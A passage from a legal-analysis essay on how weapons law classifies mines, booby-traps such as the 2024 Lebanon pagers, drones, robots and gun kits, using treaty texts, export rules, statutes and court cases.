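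A soldier can change a fuse in minutes, though, and the treaty bans stockpiling as well as use. An inspector who found Claymores stored near tripwire fuses would struggle to classify them. Human Rights Watch therefore urged governments to remove the tripwire parts permanently and report having done so. By 2006, 28 members had declared that they kept Claymore-type mines or the OZM-72, a Soviet-era mine that springs into the air before it explodes and can also be set off by command or by tripwire. Norway permanently modified its Claymores to fire only on command. Belarus decided to convert more than 200,000 OZM-72s and destroy the parts that allowed uncontrolled detonation. After such changes, classifying a mine by its design gives the same result as classifying it by its configuration, because a tripwire can't easily be reattached.

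### Vehicle mines that a person can set off

A harder dispute concerns mines that armies lay against vehicles but that people can also trigger. Some have a tripwire, or a break wire that fires the mine when it snaps. Others have a tilt rod, a thin mast that sets off the charge when a tank, a hiker or a cow pushes it over. Still others have a pressure fuse that a person's weight can trigger. These are called sensitive fuses. *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), collects governments' statements about them and finds no common understanding, although most states that had commented thought the treaty banned such mines.

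Those states judge a mine by how it works. Australia based its interpretation on the "function of the munition". Canada treated tilt-rod mines as anti-personnel mines because people could set them off inadvertently. It also thought that pressure-activated vehicle mines should need at least 150 kilograms to set them off, and Zambia wrote the same figure into its law. Even that limit leaves some risk to people, because a running adult's foot can briefly press on the ground with more than twice the person's weight.

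A smaller group, including Britain, France, Denmark and the Czech Republic, judged a mine by what its makers meant it to do. France argued that defining a weapon by its effects would go against the law of armed conflict. Britain said that "designed to" did not mean "capable of", a phrase that could cover almost any munition that a person might set off in some rare situation. Britain had still called tripwires, break wires and tilt rods unacceptable on anti-tank mines, and it accepted that the treaty banned any mine if catching people was "any part of the design purpose".

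The two readings lead to these results:

| Device | Judged by how it behaves | Judged by its makers' aim |
|---|---|---|
| Small mine that a footstep sets off | Banned | Banned |
| Vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg of pressure | Allowed | Allowed |
| Vehicle mine with a tilt rod or tripwire | Banned | Allowed, unless the makers also meant it to catch people |
| Vehicle mine with a device that fires only when someone tries to lift or defuse it | Allowed | Allowed |
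| Vehicle mine with a device that fires at an accidental knock | Banned | Allowed |

The ICRC makes two main arguments for judging mines by their behaviour. The first is that the alternative is absurd, because it would ban a small mine that maims a walker while permitting a much larger one that kills him. The second is that "design" means neither the maker's intention nor the label on the mine, and a mine that a person can easily set off is that way because of its design. The ICRC therefore also claims to be applying a design test. The disagreement is over whether the best evidence of a mine's design is what the designer intended or how the mine works.

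Britain's objection about rare accidents is a good one against a test based only on whether a person could detonate a mine, but the ICRC does not propose that test. In 2003 it referred to mines that a person can "easily" detonate, and its later *Statement on Article 2* refers to mines "likely" to be detonated by a person. Neither word covers freak accidents, but both are imprecise, and only pressure fuses have a numerical threshold.

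The negotiating history mostly favours the ICRC. Norway recalled that some delegations at the 1997 talks in Oslo wanted to copy "primarily designed" from the protocol, but that there was strong support for dropping "primarily" to widen the ban. Britain agreed that the treaty's definition was broader than the protocol's. Stephen Goose, a campaigner who attended the talks, gives a more detailed account in Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*. He says Britain proposed exempting devices that fire when someone tampers with the mine "or otherwise disturb[s]" it. Norway wanted to add "intentionally", so that a vehicle mine that exploded after an accidental knock would remain banned, and Britain accepted the change a day later.

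Goose was an advocate, so his record deserves some caution, but the word he describes is in the treaty. That word applies to anti-handling devices, which do not include an ordinary tilt rod. Still, it would be odd for negotiators to ban a protective device that fires at an accidental knock and permit a main fuse that does the same. The opposing reading is closer to the treaty's plain wording. New Zealand, which rejected that reading, admitted that it might have a "literal basis" and objected mainly that it would let states lay very sensitive mines and claim they were meant for vehicles.

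Many armies acted without waiting for agreement. Hungary withdrew 400,000 tilt-rod mines from service, and in 2001 Sweden ordered its forces to remove the tripwires from certain vehicle mines before taking them out of storage. As with the Claymore, soldiers could choose how Slovenia's TMRP-6 would be set off. It normally fired under heavy pressure, but under its manual they could attach a tilt rod when they expected tanks. Slovenia said it could discuss banning the rod and keeping the pressure fuse.

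This argument now concerns fewer states. On 27 June 2025, Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each exit took effect six months later, the last being Poland's on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five cited the threat to their region's security. Ukraine announced that it had suspended the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. The treaty still binds 162 states, including new members such as Lebanon. The five that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so only its narrower "primarily designed" definition now applies to their tilt-rod mines. In 2006 Estonia had said that nobody should use mines with tripwires, break wires or tilt rods.

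### Mines made from household goods

People who build improvised mines usually leave no drawings, manual or label as evidence of the design. In 2024, improvised mines that victims set off caused 2,077 casualties, compared with 1,540 from manufactured anti-personnel mines, according to MAG (2025), a mine-clearance charity.

The Mine Ban Treaty also applies to improvised mines. ICRC's *Views and recommendations on improvised explosive devices* (2019) reports that the treaty's negotiators rejected an amendment naming improvised mines because they thought the definition already covered them. Members have since confirmed this at their meetings. The ICRC takes "design" in the definition to mean the weapon's normal functioning, whoever made it, and treats a munition as a complete device with every component it needs to work.

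Under that approach, the trigger again decides the classification. A home-made charge under a pressure plate that a footstep can set off is an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC cites reports that 10 kilograms, the weight of a young child, is often enough to trigger such plates. If the builder connects the same charge to a radio receiver so that someone watching can set it off, it is no longer an anti-personnel mine, although it may be one of the protocol's "other devices". If only a vehicle can set it off, it is a vehicle mine. People often call all three "improvised explosive devices", and the ICRC complained that this loose term made it unclear which ones the treaty covers.

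Classifying a device as an anti-personnel mine affects what a government has to do. Each member of the Mine Ban Treaty must clear anti-personnel mines, including those laid by rebels, from territory under its control within ten years, although it can ask for extensions. It must also report the mined areas it knows of. If officials record these mines as "explosive devices", they may overlook both obligations.

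People who build improvised mines use everyday materials, including fuel, and the ICRC has seen charges inside food containers. The Mine Ban Treaty does not regulate these materials on their own. A fuel can and a piece of metal are not a munition, and Article 2 has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, under which a precursor is a chemical weapon as soon as someone holds it for a prohibited purpose. The treaty's ban on developing and producing mines may cover a person who has started building one. Governments need other laws to intervene earlier, such as the EU's limits on ingredients for homemade explosives.

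The ICRC says a booby-trap can also be an anti-personnel mine if it meets the treaty's definition. For example, a charge behind a door that explodes when someone opens it might be both. An object that a person carries is less likely to qualify, because the treaty defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface.

### The pagers and radios in Lebanon

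On the afternoon of 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given its members exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Hundreds of its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, was then fighting Israel. The fullest legal account of the facts is the Lieber Institute's *Well, it Depends* (2024), which relies on reporting by the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

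Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, feared that Israel was tracking the group's members through their mobile phones, and in February 2024 the group decided to use simpler equipment. Israel had anticipated this and set up a shell company in Hungary, B.A.C. Consulting, which obtained a licence from the Taiwanese firm Gold Apollo to make pagers. Hezbollah ordered 5,000 of the pagers through an intermediary. Their batteries contained small amounts of PETN, an explosive that is difficult to detect. On the day of the attack, a special encrypted message armed the charges. The pagers exploded when the holder pressed two buttons to read the message or, according to other accounts, when a second message arrived.

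The pagers killed 12 people, including two children, and injured nearly 3,000, mostly in the hands and face. The two attacks together killed more than 30 people, according to Lebanon's health ministry. Most of the casualties appear to have been Hezbollah operatives, but some pagers had gone to medical staff and to allies such as Iran's ambassador. No state claimed responsibility at first, but in November 2024 the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that he had approved the operation.

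Israel has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and a pager on a belt is a poor fit for the definition of a mine. But Israel has accepted Amended Protocol II, which also applies to conflicts with armed groups. The protocol defines a booby-trap as a device or material "designed, constructed or adapted to kill or injure" that works unexpectedly when a person disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. The pager easily meets this definition if the holder detonated it by pressing a button.

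If a second message from Israel detonated a pager, the victim did not have to do anything, and "other devices" seems the closer category because it includes munitions set off by remote control. But these must also be "manually-emplaced". In the Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (2024), published the day after the first explosions, William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, thought "manually" referred to munitions that a person puts in place directly, which nobody had done with the pagers. He classified them as booby-traps, based on early information that use or movement set them off after the signal had armed them. On his reading of "manually", a pager that exploded purely by remote command might be neither a booby-trap nor an "other device", although it would look the same and cause the same injuries.

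Much of the argument about the attack concerned its targets. *Well, it Depends* argues that the pagers were probably military objectives, because Hezbollah bought them for secure communication with its fighters, and that the attack as a whole appears proportionate given the harm it did to Hezbollah's communications and commanders. It withholds a firm verdict until more facts emerge. *Was 'Operation Below the Belt' Legal?*, from the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group, defends the attack more strongly, citing the protocol's distinction between military and civilian targets.

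However, Article 7(2) of the protocol forbids certain devices, with no exception for military targets. If it covers the pagers, the attack was unlawful even if only fighters were holding them.

### Whether rebuilding a pager counts as designing it

Article 7(2) prohibits booby-traps and other devices "in the form of apparently harmless portable objects" that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". A pager is portable and looks harmless, so the dispute is about whether it was "specifically designed and constructed" to contain explosives. The Chemical Weapons Convention raises a similar question about munitions "specifically designed" to release poison. One example is the industrial gas cylinder at Kafr Zeita, to which someone had added fins and a nose cap.

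Boothby distinguished between booby-trapping an object, for example by fixing a charge to a door or drawer, and making a booby-trap that looks like a harmless object. Article 7(1) lists things that nobody may booby-trap, among them corpses, medical equipment, children's toys and food. Article 7(2) bans booby-traps disguised as harmless objects. Boothby provisionally put the pagers in the disguised group, although he described them as ordinary pagers that somebody had "adapted", and he warned that much would depend on how they had been made.

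Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, also called the operation illegal in *Israel's Exploding Pagers Operation against Hezbollah was a Highly Illegal Booby Trap* (O'Connell, 2024). Brian Finucane, a former adviser to the US State Department, saw a "strong basis" for concluding that Israel had violated Article 7(2), according to *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* (Giacomo, 2024).

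Aurel Sari of the University of Exeter and the German international lawyer Stefan Talmon disagreed, arguing that Article 7(2) does not cover the pagers because they were existing pagers that someone had modified.

The protocol's wording gives this view considerable support. Its definition of a booby-trap includes things "adapted" to kill, while Article 7(2) uses only "designed and constructed". When drafters include a word in one article and omit it from another, the omission is usually deliberate. Unlike Article 7(2), English law on offensive weapons explicitly covers an article "made or adapted" for causing injury.

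Article 7(1) also allows booby-traps on kitchen utensils in military establishments. That permission would have little effect if Article 7(2) already banned every portable household object with a charge inside. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* explains Article 7(2) as a way to stop the production of large quantities of dangerous objects that could be scattered about and attract civilians, especially children. A soldier who hollows out one radio and leaves it in a bunker is not producing such objects in large quantities.

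Lucas Roorda replied in Opinio Juris' *Is it Cake?* (2024) that excluding modified products opens a legal gap that conflicts with the protocol's purpose and its other provisions. A state could use such a gap by buying real pagers and rebuilding them, which would be cheaper than making imitations and more likely to fool the victim. A person who picks up one of these pagers cannot tell whether a factory or a workshop put the explosive inside.

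The argument from kitchen utensils can also be answered. Article 7(1) covers traps "attached to or associated with" an object, such as a charge wired to a saucepan, while Article 7(2) covers objects that *contain* explosives. Neither rule therefore makes the other pointless, even if Article 7(2) includes rebuilt goods.

Sari (2024) responded a week later in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps*, but their exchange did not settle the matter. The protocol's earlier version gives each side some support. The 1980 text, published in East Germany's official gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984), banned harmless-looking portable booby-traps that were designed and constructed to contain explosives *and* to detonate when a person disturbed or approached them. In 1996 governments dropped the condition about detonation and added "other devices". This suggests they wanted the rule to apply however the object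 was set off, so the uncertainty about the second message should not exempt the pagers. But they kept "designed and constructed" when they could have added "adapted".

The answer may depend more on how Israel made the pagers than on the meaning of "designed". Sari and Talmon assume that the agents started from an existing product. According to *Well, it Depends*, however, B.A.C. itself "produced" specially designed pagers for Hezbollah under licence, with explosive in the batteries from the start. Former Israeli agents later told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that they had made the pager slightly larger to fit the explosive. If so, the narrow reading would probably also cover the pagers, despite the licence and brand name, because someone had changed the pager's shape to hold a charge and then made thousands of them.

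If the agents had instead opened finished pagers and swapped the batteries, the protocol's text would favour Sari and Talmon, and Roorda would have to rely mainly on its purpose. The same question remains for the walkie-talkies, which Hezbollah may have used since 2015, and less is known about them. Lawyers who wrote in September and October 2024 had only press reports to rely on, and the *60 Minutes* interview came two months later.

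## Drones judged by what they could lift and what is attached

Much of the argument over the pagers in Lebanon was about how they were made. That matters far less under the main international rule on drones, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Officials applying it work out how much an aircraft could carry and how far, even if it has only ever carried cameras. Laws on armed civilian drones, by contrast, apply only once somebody has attached a weapon.

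### Half a tonne over 300 kilometres

States founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. They set the payload threshold at 500 kg, about what they expected a crude nuclear warhead to weigh, and the range threshold at 300 km, a distance that would matter between neighbouring enemies. A drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km is in Category I, and members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to its export, according to *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-licensing office.

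Any other drone that can fly 300 km is in Category II, and members decide on its export case by case. The regime's technical handbook, MTCR (2017), shows a tiny one that takes off from an elastic catapult and carries 1 kg of cameras for 400 km. The handbook explains that a nuclear weapon has a minimum weight because it needs a critical mass of material, while chemical and biological weapons have no such minimum.

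The MTCR annex defines payload as the total mass a drone can carry or deliver that is "not used to maintain flight". This measures what the drone can lift, so half a tonne of cameras counts the same as half a tonne of explosive. Parachutes and bomb racks also count towards the payload if someone can remove them without damaging the structure. A drone that could take a 480 kg bomb 300 km on a removable 25 kg rack therefore has a payload of 505 kg and is in Category I.

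A drone is hard to judge by its payload because the payload varies. The airframe can lift a certain weight, which the operator divides between load and fuel, so the drone can carry less on a longer flight. Under the annex, governments are to consider this trade-off when they review an export.

Suppose a company sells a survey drone with a bay that holds 300 kg of instruments. The drone can lift 700 kg of load and fuel together, and it burns 0.5 kg of fuel per kilometre. With a full bay, it can carry 400 kg of fuel, enough to fly 800 km, and the brochure lists its payload as 300 kg. But a 300 km flight needs only 150 kg of fuel, which leaves 550 kg for load. The drone is therefore in Category I, regardless of the size of its bay. A smaller model that can lift 600 kg in total could carry 450 kg with the same amount of fuel, so it is in Category II.

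| One-way distance | Fuel needed | Load left, 700 kg drone | Load left, 600 kg drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 100 kg | 600 kg | 500 kg |
| 300 km | 150 kg | 550 kg | 450 kg |
| 400 km | 200 kg | 500 kg | 400 kg |
| 800 km | 400 kg | 300 kg | 200 kg |

The smaller drone can carry 500 kg or fly 300 km, but not both on the same flight. With this engine, the dividing line is a total of 650 kg. Real calculations are more complicated because an aircraft burns more fuel when it is heavy.

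It is harder to decide how much rebuilding to allow. The airframe in the example can lift 550 kg, but its bay is made for 300 kg, so carrying the full load would mean enlarging the bay or hanging the rest outside. The handbook warns that a drone's "inherent capability" may differ significantly from its maker's specifications, and that owners can change the balance by adjusting the fuel or through "other modifications". It doesn't define the point at which a modified drone becomes a different aircraft, so a licensing officer and a manufacturer could disagree about this even if they agreed on every figure in the table.

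The threshold also treats some military drones more lightly than scientific ones. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities by the thousand, is built to crash into its target. It weighs about 200 kg, including a warhead of about 50 kg, so even trading fuel for payload could not put it in Category I. The Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone that NASA has also flown over hurricanes, is in Category I even when it carries only scientific instruments. The difference reflects the regime's original concern with nuclear weapons, since a Global Hawk could lift a crude nuclear warhead and a Shahed could not.

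### Missile or aircraft

The United States helped write this rule and has since found ways around its consequences. Fighter jets such as the F-16 can carry several tonnes well over 300 km, but the MTCR does not cover them because they have pilots. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that carries missiles and bombs, flies much like a small plane and returns to base, yet the annex groups it with cruise missiles.

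On 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat some Category I drones as Category II, provided they could not fly faster than 800 km per hour. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, the change concerned drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* records that the Commerce Department added the change to its regulations in January 2021 and that the Biden administration kept the policy.

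The speed limit was meant to separate drones from cruise missiles. According to the MTCR handbook, drones typically fly at 360 to 640 km per hour and cruise missiles usually fly somewhat below 900 km per hour. But the handbook puts the slowest cruise missiles at about 610 km per hour, so the speed limit alone would not have excluded all of them. This may be why the policy covered only a "carefully selected subset" of slow drones, which left the selection to officials.

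On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests for military drones much as it reviews those for crewed fighter aircraft, case by case under its general policy on arms sales. Reuters (2025) reported that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reaper drones and could help buyers such as the United Arab Emirates.

*The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the change by arguing that many modern drones technically meet the Category I definition without posing the nuclear threat that the regime's founders had in mind. It was published on New Paradigms Forum, the website of Christopher Ford, who was a senior State Department official when the 2020 policy appeared. There is also a commercial argument, because China, which is not a member of the regime, has sold armed drones to countries that could not get American ones. The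 Washington Institute (2025) supported the new policy as a way to compete in a crowded market, although it noted that the administration had not set out clear principles on which drones could go to whom.

The 2025 policy is a weak reading of the text. The Category I entry names reconnaissance and target drones, which also return from their missions, and the guidelines tell members to exercise restraint regardless of a transfer's purpose. The handbook adds that people have converted other drones to carry warheads, which in effect makes them cruise missiles for that mission. But the regime is a political arrangement with no court, and each member decides on its own exports, so Washington did not need to persuade anyone else of its reading. The risk is that other members, including Russia, can do the same. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*,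 the State Department said its reviews would still avoid contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Both changes affected how the United States treats drones above the threshold, but left the threshold itself in place. A Reaper can still carry more than 500 kg over 300 km, and the MTCR still calls for the greatest restraint above that line.

### Spray tanks and the current American rules

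The MTCR annex has a separate entry for drones with spray tanks larger than 20 litres, which covers them regardless of range or payload. The commerce bureau's FAQ for exporters states that drones below the range and payload limits are outside the MTCR, but it does not account for this entry.

According to the handbook, the entry exists because spraying an aerosol cloud is the most effective way to spread a chemical or biological agent. The handbook acknowledges that most automated sprayers are farm machines, which typically fly for no more than a few hours and stay within a couple of miles. But a short range offers little protection if an attacker can drive the drone to the edge of a city.

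Ordinary farm drones can now have tanks well above the 20-litre threshold, which once applied to unusual machines. The Agras T100, which the Chinese manufacturer DJI launched worldwide in July 2025, has a 100-litre spray tank, according to DroneXL (2025). In 2026 DJI Agriculture estimated that farmers were using 600,000 agricultural drones in more than 100 countries, though not all of them have tanks above 20 litres. A cargo drone that could easily lift a 25-litre tank is outside the entry until somebody designs or modifies it to take one, because the drafters used a design test here rather than "capable of".

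The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), an interim rule issued in January, kept the 20-litre figure but eased licensing for the sprayers it covers. Exporters had needed an individual licence to send such a sprayer almost anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. They can now send one to a list of close partners under a licence exception, as long as they meet notification and reporting requirements. The exception does not cover any drone that can deliver 500 kg over 300 km. The bureau expected the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 30 a year.

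India also now lets exporters of some categories of drone obtain a single three-year authorisation instead of a licence for each similar shipment, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates.

The final American rule took effect on 13 August 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had been restricting drones on national security grounds once they could stay airborne for 30 minutes. It raised that to three hours and dropped a condition about flying in strong gusts. The law firm Steptoe sets out the details, which produce the following scheme for drones that the Commerce Department regulates:

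| Type of drone | Rule for exporters since August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Flies for less than 3 hours and less than 300 km | No licence for most destinations |
| Flies for 3 hours or more | National security controls |
| Can fly 300 km, or sprays from a tank above 20 litres | Missile controls, with a licence exception for close partners |
| Can deliver 500 kg over 300 km | Missile controls, without that exception |
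| Specially designed for military use | Stricter military controls |

Under the rule, a cheap, short-range drone loses its lighter treatment if its maker has fitted it with certain controlled thermal cameras, lasers or navigation instruments. The bureau did not want an adversary to buy a cheap drone, remove the camera and throw the rest away. The payload can therefore change the status of the whole aircraft, even though the concern is about the camera.

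Second, if a manufacturer adds even a minor feature for a military customer that it would not also include for civilians, the drone needs review as a possible military aircraft. This is how the bureau explains the term "specially designed". A photography drone with one such feature could therefore be "specially designed" for military use under US rules, but not under the MTCR annex, which defines the term much more narrowly.

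### What counts as arming a civilian drone

Export rules cover drones leaving the country, so they did not apply in July 2015, when a Connecticut student, Austin Haughwout, posted a video of a home-made quadcopter firing a handgun in the woods. Local police could not find a law he had broken. In December he posted another video, of a drone roasting a turkey with a flamethrower. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigated, and in 2016 a federal judge ordered him to comply with its subpoenas, but Congress had not yet passed a law specifically on armed civilian drones.

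Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to operate a drone that is "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA has authorised it, and sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The drone's range and lifting capacity are irrelevant. A quadcopter that is legal to fly with a camera becomes illegal to fly without that authorisation when its owner attaches a pistol, and legal again when the owner removes it. Of all the rules on drones, this one comes closest to the popular idea that weapons law depends on payload.

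Congress took its definition of "dangerous weapon" from the law on bringing weapons into federal buildings. It covers any device, material or substance that someone uses to cause death or serious injury, or that is "readily capable" of causing them, but exempts a pocket knife with a blade shorter than two and a half inches. In 2019 the FAA gave guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples of dangerous items people had attached to drones.

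The borrowed definition works better for buildings than for farms. Some pesticides are readily capable of killing a person, so a crop-spraying drone might literally be carrying a dangerous weapon. The FAA already certifies agricultural operators, and a court would probably avoid that result, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond* for chemicals put on a doorknob. The text also leaves open whether the drone itself can be the weapon. A heavy drone flown into a crowd can kill without carrying anything, but "equipped or armed with" suggests something added to the aircraft.

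The offence in section 363 is operating the drone. Someone who has bolted a gun to a quadcopter in a garage has not yet broken this provision, and an inspector who arrives after the flight may find nothing attached. States have tried to intervene at other points:

- Nevada punishes the act of weaponising a drone as well as flying one.
- Florida forbids possessing a drone with a weapon, explosive or ammunition attached.
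- Oregon makes it a crime to operate a drone that is capable of firing a bullet, even if it never fires.
- North Dakota bars the police from using drones with lethal weapons, which by implication leaves them free to use less-lethal ones.

Florida's rule lets the police act earliest, because they can act on what they find in a garage. But it does not cover somebody who keeps the drone and the explosive in separate cupboards, because nothing is attached. Prosecutors then need laws on explosives or attempted crimes, which depend on what the person intends. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Nashville who, it alleged, was about to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation. The charges included attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a term that covers ordinary bombs in federal criminal law.

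### Racing drones at war

The war in Ukraine has shown that arming a consumer drone no longer takes much time or skill. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Hobbyists developed them for racing, but both armies in Ukraine fit them with small warheads and fly them into vehicles, trenches and individual soldiers. One costs a few hundred dollars, most of the parts are Chinese products also sold to hobbyists, and a crew can attach the warhead shortly before launch. Ukrainian workshops and factories made well over a million in 2024. Some newer ones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target.

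Soldiers also use camera drones straight from the shop. The DJI Mavic 3, a folding quadcopter popular with photographers, weighs about 900 grams. Troops on both sides use it to find targets, and it can drop a grenade when fitted with a small release device.

These drones fall far below all the MTCR's thresholds. Their range is a few kilometres or a few tens of kilometres, and an FPV drone usually carries no more than a few kilograms. The old American endurance rule did not cover them either. An FPV drone seldom flies for the required 30 minutes. The Mavic 3, one of the most useful military scouts of the war, can fly for 46, but the rule covered drones in that class only if they could cope with gusts of 46.3 km per hour. DJI rates the Mavic for winds of 12 metres per second, or about 43 km per hour, so on those figures it was not controlled.

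Lowering the thresholds would not solve this, because a limit low enough to cover an FPV drone would also cover most hobby aircraft, and an army can buy the motors and circuit boards separately and assemble the drone itself. Exporting governments have therefore relied mainly on asking who is buying and why. In December 2022 the European Union banned exports of drone engines to Russia, and to countries such as Iran if the engines might end up in drones for Russia.

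China's rules matter most, because its factories supply both sides of the war in Ukraine. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying it opposed the use of its products in combat. On 31 July 2023 China's commerce ministry announced export controls on certain drone engines, thermal cameras, radars and other equipment, starting on 1 September. It also announced temporary controls on some heavier consumer drones. The ability to drop a load was one of the features that could bring a drone under these controls.

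A year later the ministry ended the temporary controls on consumer drones and tightened the rules on parts. It also forbade exporters to sell any unlisted civilian drone if they know, or should know, that it is for military use, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. With this catch-all control, the rules for consumer drones came to depend mostly on the seller's knowledge instead of a technical list. In its similar rule of August 2026, the American Commerce Department freed most short-endurance drones from national security licensing but kept a licence requirement for military users and uses in certain countries. Officials can also write to an individual company and require a licence for particular sales.

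An end-use rule is limited by what the seller can find out. A wholesaler in Shenzhen may sell 5,000 motors to a trading firm in a third country that says it supplies model shops, and the firm may resell them to a drone factory near the front. The size of the order can be a warning sign, as it was with thiodiglycol, since few model shops need 5,000 identical motors, but a buyer can split the order among several companies. Chinese parts have kept reaching both armies, so the Chinese rules have not stopped the trade, although they may have made it slower and more expensive.

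### The robot makers' pledge

Walking robots raised the same problem before most countries had laws about them. In February 2021 the American art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and let people drive it over the internet. Boston Dynamics objected that this misrepresented a machine it sold for work such as inspecting industrial sites, and its terms of sale forbade using Spot as a weapon. At an army trade show later that year, another American firm, Ghost Robotics, displayed its own four-legged robot with a rifle on its back.

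On 6 October 2022 the robotics companies Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, which is Chinese, published an open letter. They promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that makes them work, and not to help others do so. They said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They also called on lawmakers to help.

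The promise covers design, sale and later support, where a maker has some influence. It has less effect after that, because a buyer can hide their plans, resell the robot or screw a bracket to it, and the letter created no inspections or penalties. Ghost Robotics did not sign. The signatories also said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, which leaves room for argument about which technologies already existed.

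In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising in Cambodia with a robot dog that carried an automatic rifle. Observers identified it as a Unitree model, and Unitree has said that it does not sell to the military. Both claims may be true, because an army can buy a commercial robot through a dealer and fit the rifle itself, without the maker's involvement.

A technical lock might be more effective than a promise. A maker could program its robot not to walk with unapproved equipment, much as some printers won't work with other firms' ink. But the lock would also stop a university from fitting its own sensor, and much of the robot's value comes from its ability to carry almost anything. A determined army could also get around the lock by replacing the control software.

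In 2023 Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to ban making, selling or operating robots and drones with weapons mounted on them, with exceptions that included military work. Boston Dynamics and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill. Unlike the pledge, such a law would bind a buyer who adds the weapon.

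## Gun kits and converted bombers, or how law treats what a thing could become

American law on armed drones applies once somebody flies a drone with a weapon attached. American gun law applies earlier, to some objects that cannot yet fire a bullet, because their owners could soon make them do so. Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles and bombers, since either side could change what a weapon carried without the other noticing. Lawmakers and negotiators both had to decide how to treat a latent configuration, a setup that someone could create but has not yet created.

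Two American statutes use the word "readily" to cover more than weapons that already work. The National Firearms Act of 1934 taxes and registers weapons that Congress associated with gangsters, including machine guns and rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches. The Gun Control Act of 1968 also covers ordinary guns, and it requires commercial sellers to hold licences, keep records, check buyers' backgrounds and sell guns with serial numbers. A thing is *readily convertible* if someone can turn it into a regulated thing with little time, skill or equipment.

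### A pistol that could become two rifles

Thompson/Center Arms made the Contender, a single-shot pistol with a removable barrel and handle. For a short time in 1985 it also sold a kit containing a shoulder stock, a wooden fore-end and a 21-inch barrel. Fitting all three parts made a long rifle, which the 1934 Act does not regulate, but adding the stock and keeping the pistol's 10-inch barrel made a short-barrelled rifle, which the Act does regulate. Either change took a few minutes at most. Making a short-barrelled rifle without approval could bring ten years in prison, even for someone who did not know the rule.

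The federal firearms bureau, now the ATF, told the company that the pistol and kit together already counted as a short-barrelled rifle. The company paid the $200 tax on one set and sued for a refund. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a firm "makes" such a rifle by packing the parts together.

The government compared the package to a bicycle sold in a crate for assembly at home. Justice Souter, writing for three justices, accepted the comparison up to a point. He reasoned that a set of parts that can form only a short-barrelled rifle already counts as one, because the Act defines "make" to include manufacturing or "otherwise producing" a firearm as well as putting it together. He would also have covered a lawful gun sold with extra parts whose only use is to turn it into a regulated weapon, such as a carbine with everything needed to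 make it a machine gun. But the crated parts could make only a bicycle, while the Contender package could make a pistol, a long rifle or a short one, and it had an obvious use for people who wanted the first two.

Souter found nothing in the wording, structure or history of the Act that settled this last case. He therefore applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in favour of the person it might punish. The dispute was over a tax refund, but people can be imprisoned under the same definition. Stephen Halbrook, who argued the case for the company, describes the ruling as resting on that point. Justice Stevens objected that the company had received fair warning and risked only $200. That was true of the company, but a court cannot easily read the definition one way when taxing a manufacturer and another way when a hobbyist is prosecuted for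 owning the same parts.

Justices Scalia and Thomas supplied the other two votes for the company on a different ground. They thought no one had made a rifle until it was assembled, unless Congress had expressly covered "combinations of parts", as it had for machine guns. Scalia also pointed to the company's intention, citing the warning it had carved into the stock that federal law prohibited using the stock with a barrel under 16 inches. Souter replied that letting a maker escape liability by carving a warning would cross "the line between lenity and credulity".

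The four dissenters complained that the ruling replaced one loophole with another, because a seller could avoid the Act by putting a long barrel in the box. Souter's test does have this weakness, since it depends on the other parts having a genuine use, and a court would have to notice when a seller had included them for show. Without the test, however, someone who owned a lawful pistol and a lawful rifle kit would possess an unlawful weapon even if they never intended to assemble one.

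### The bump stock and the trigger

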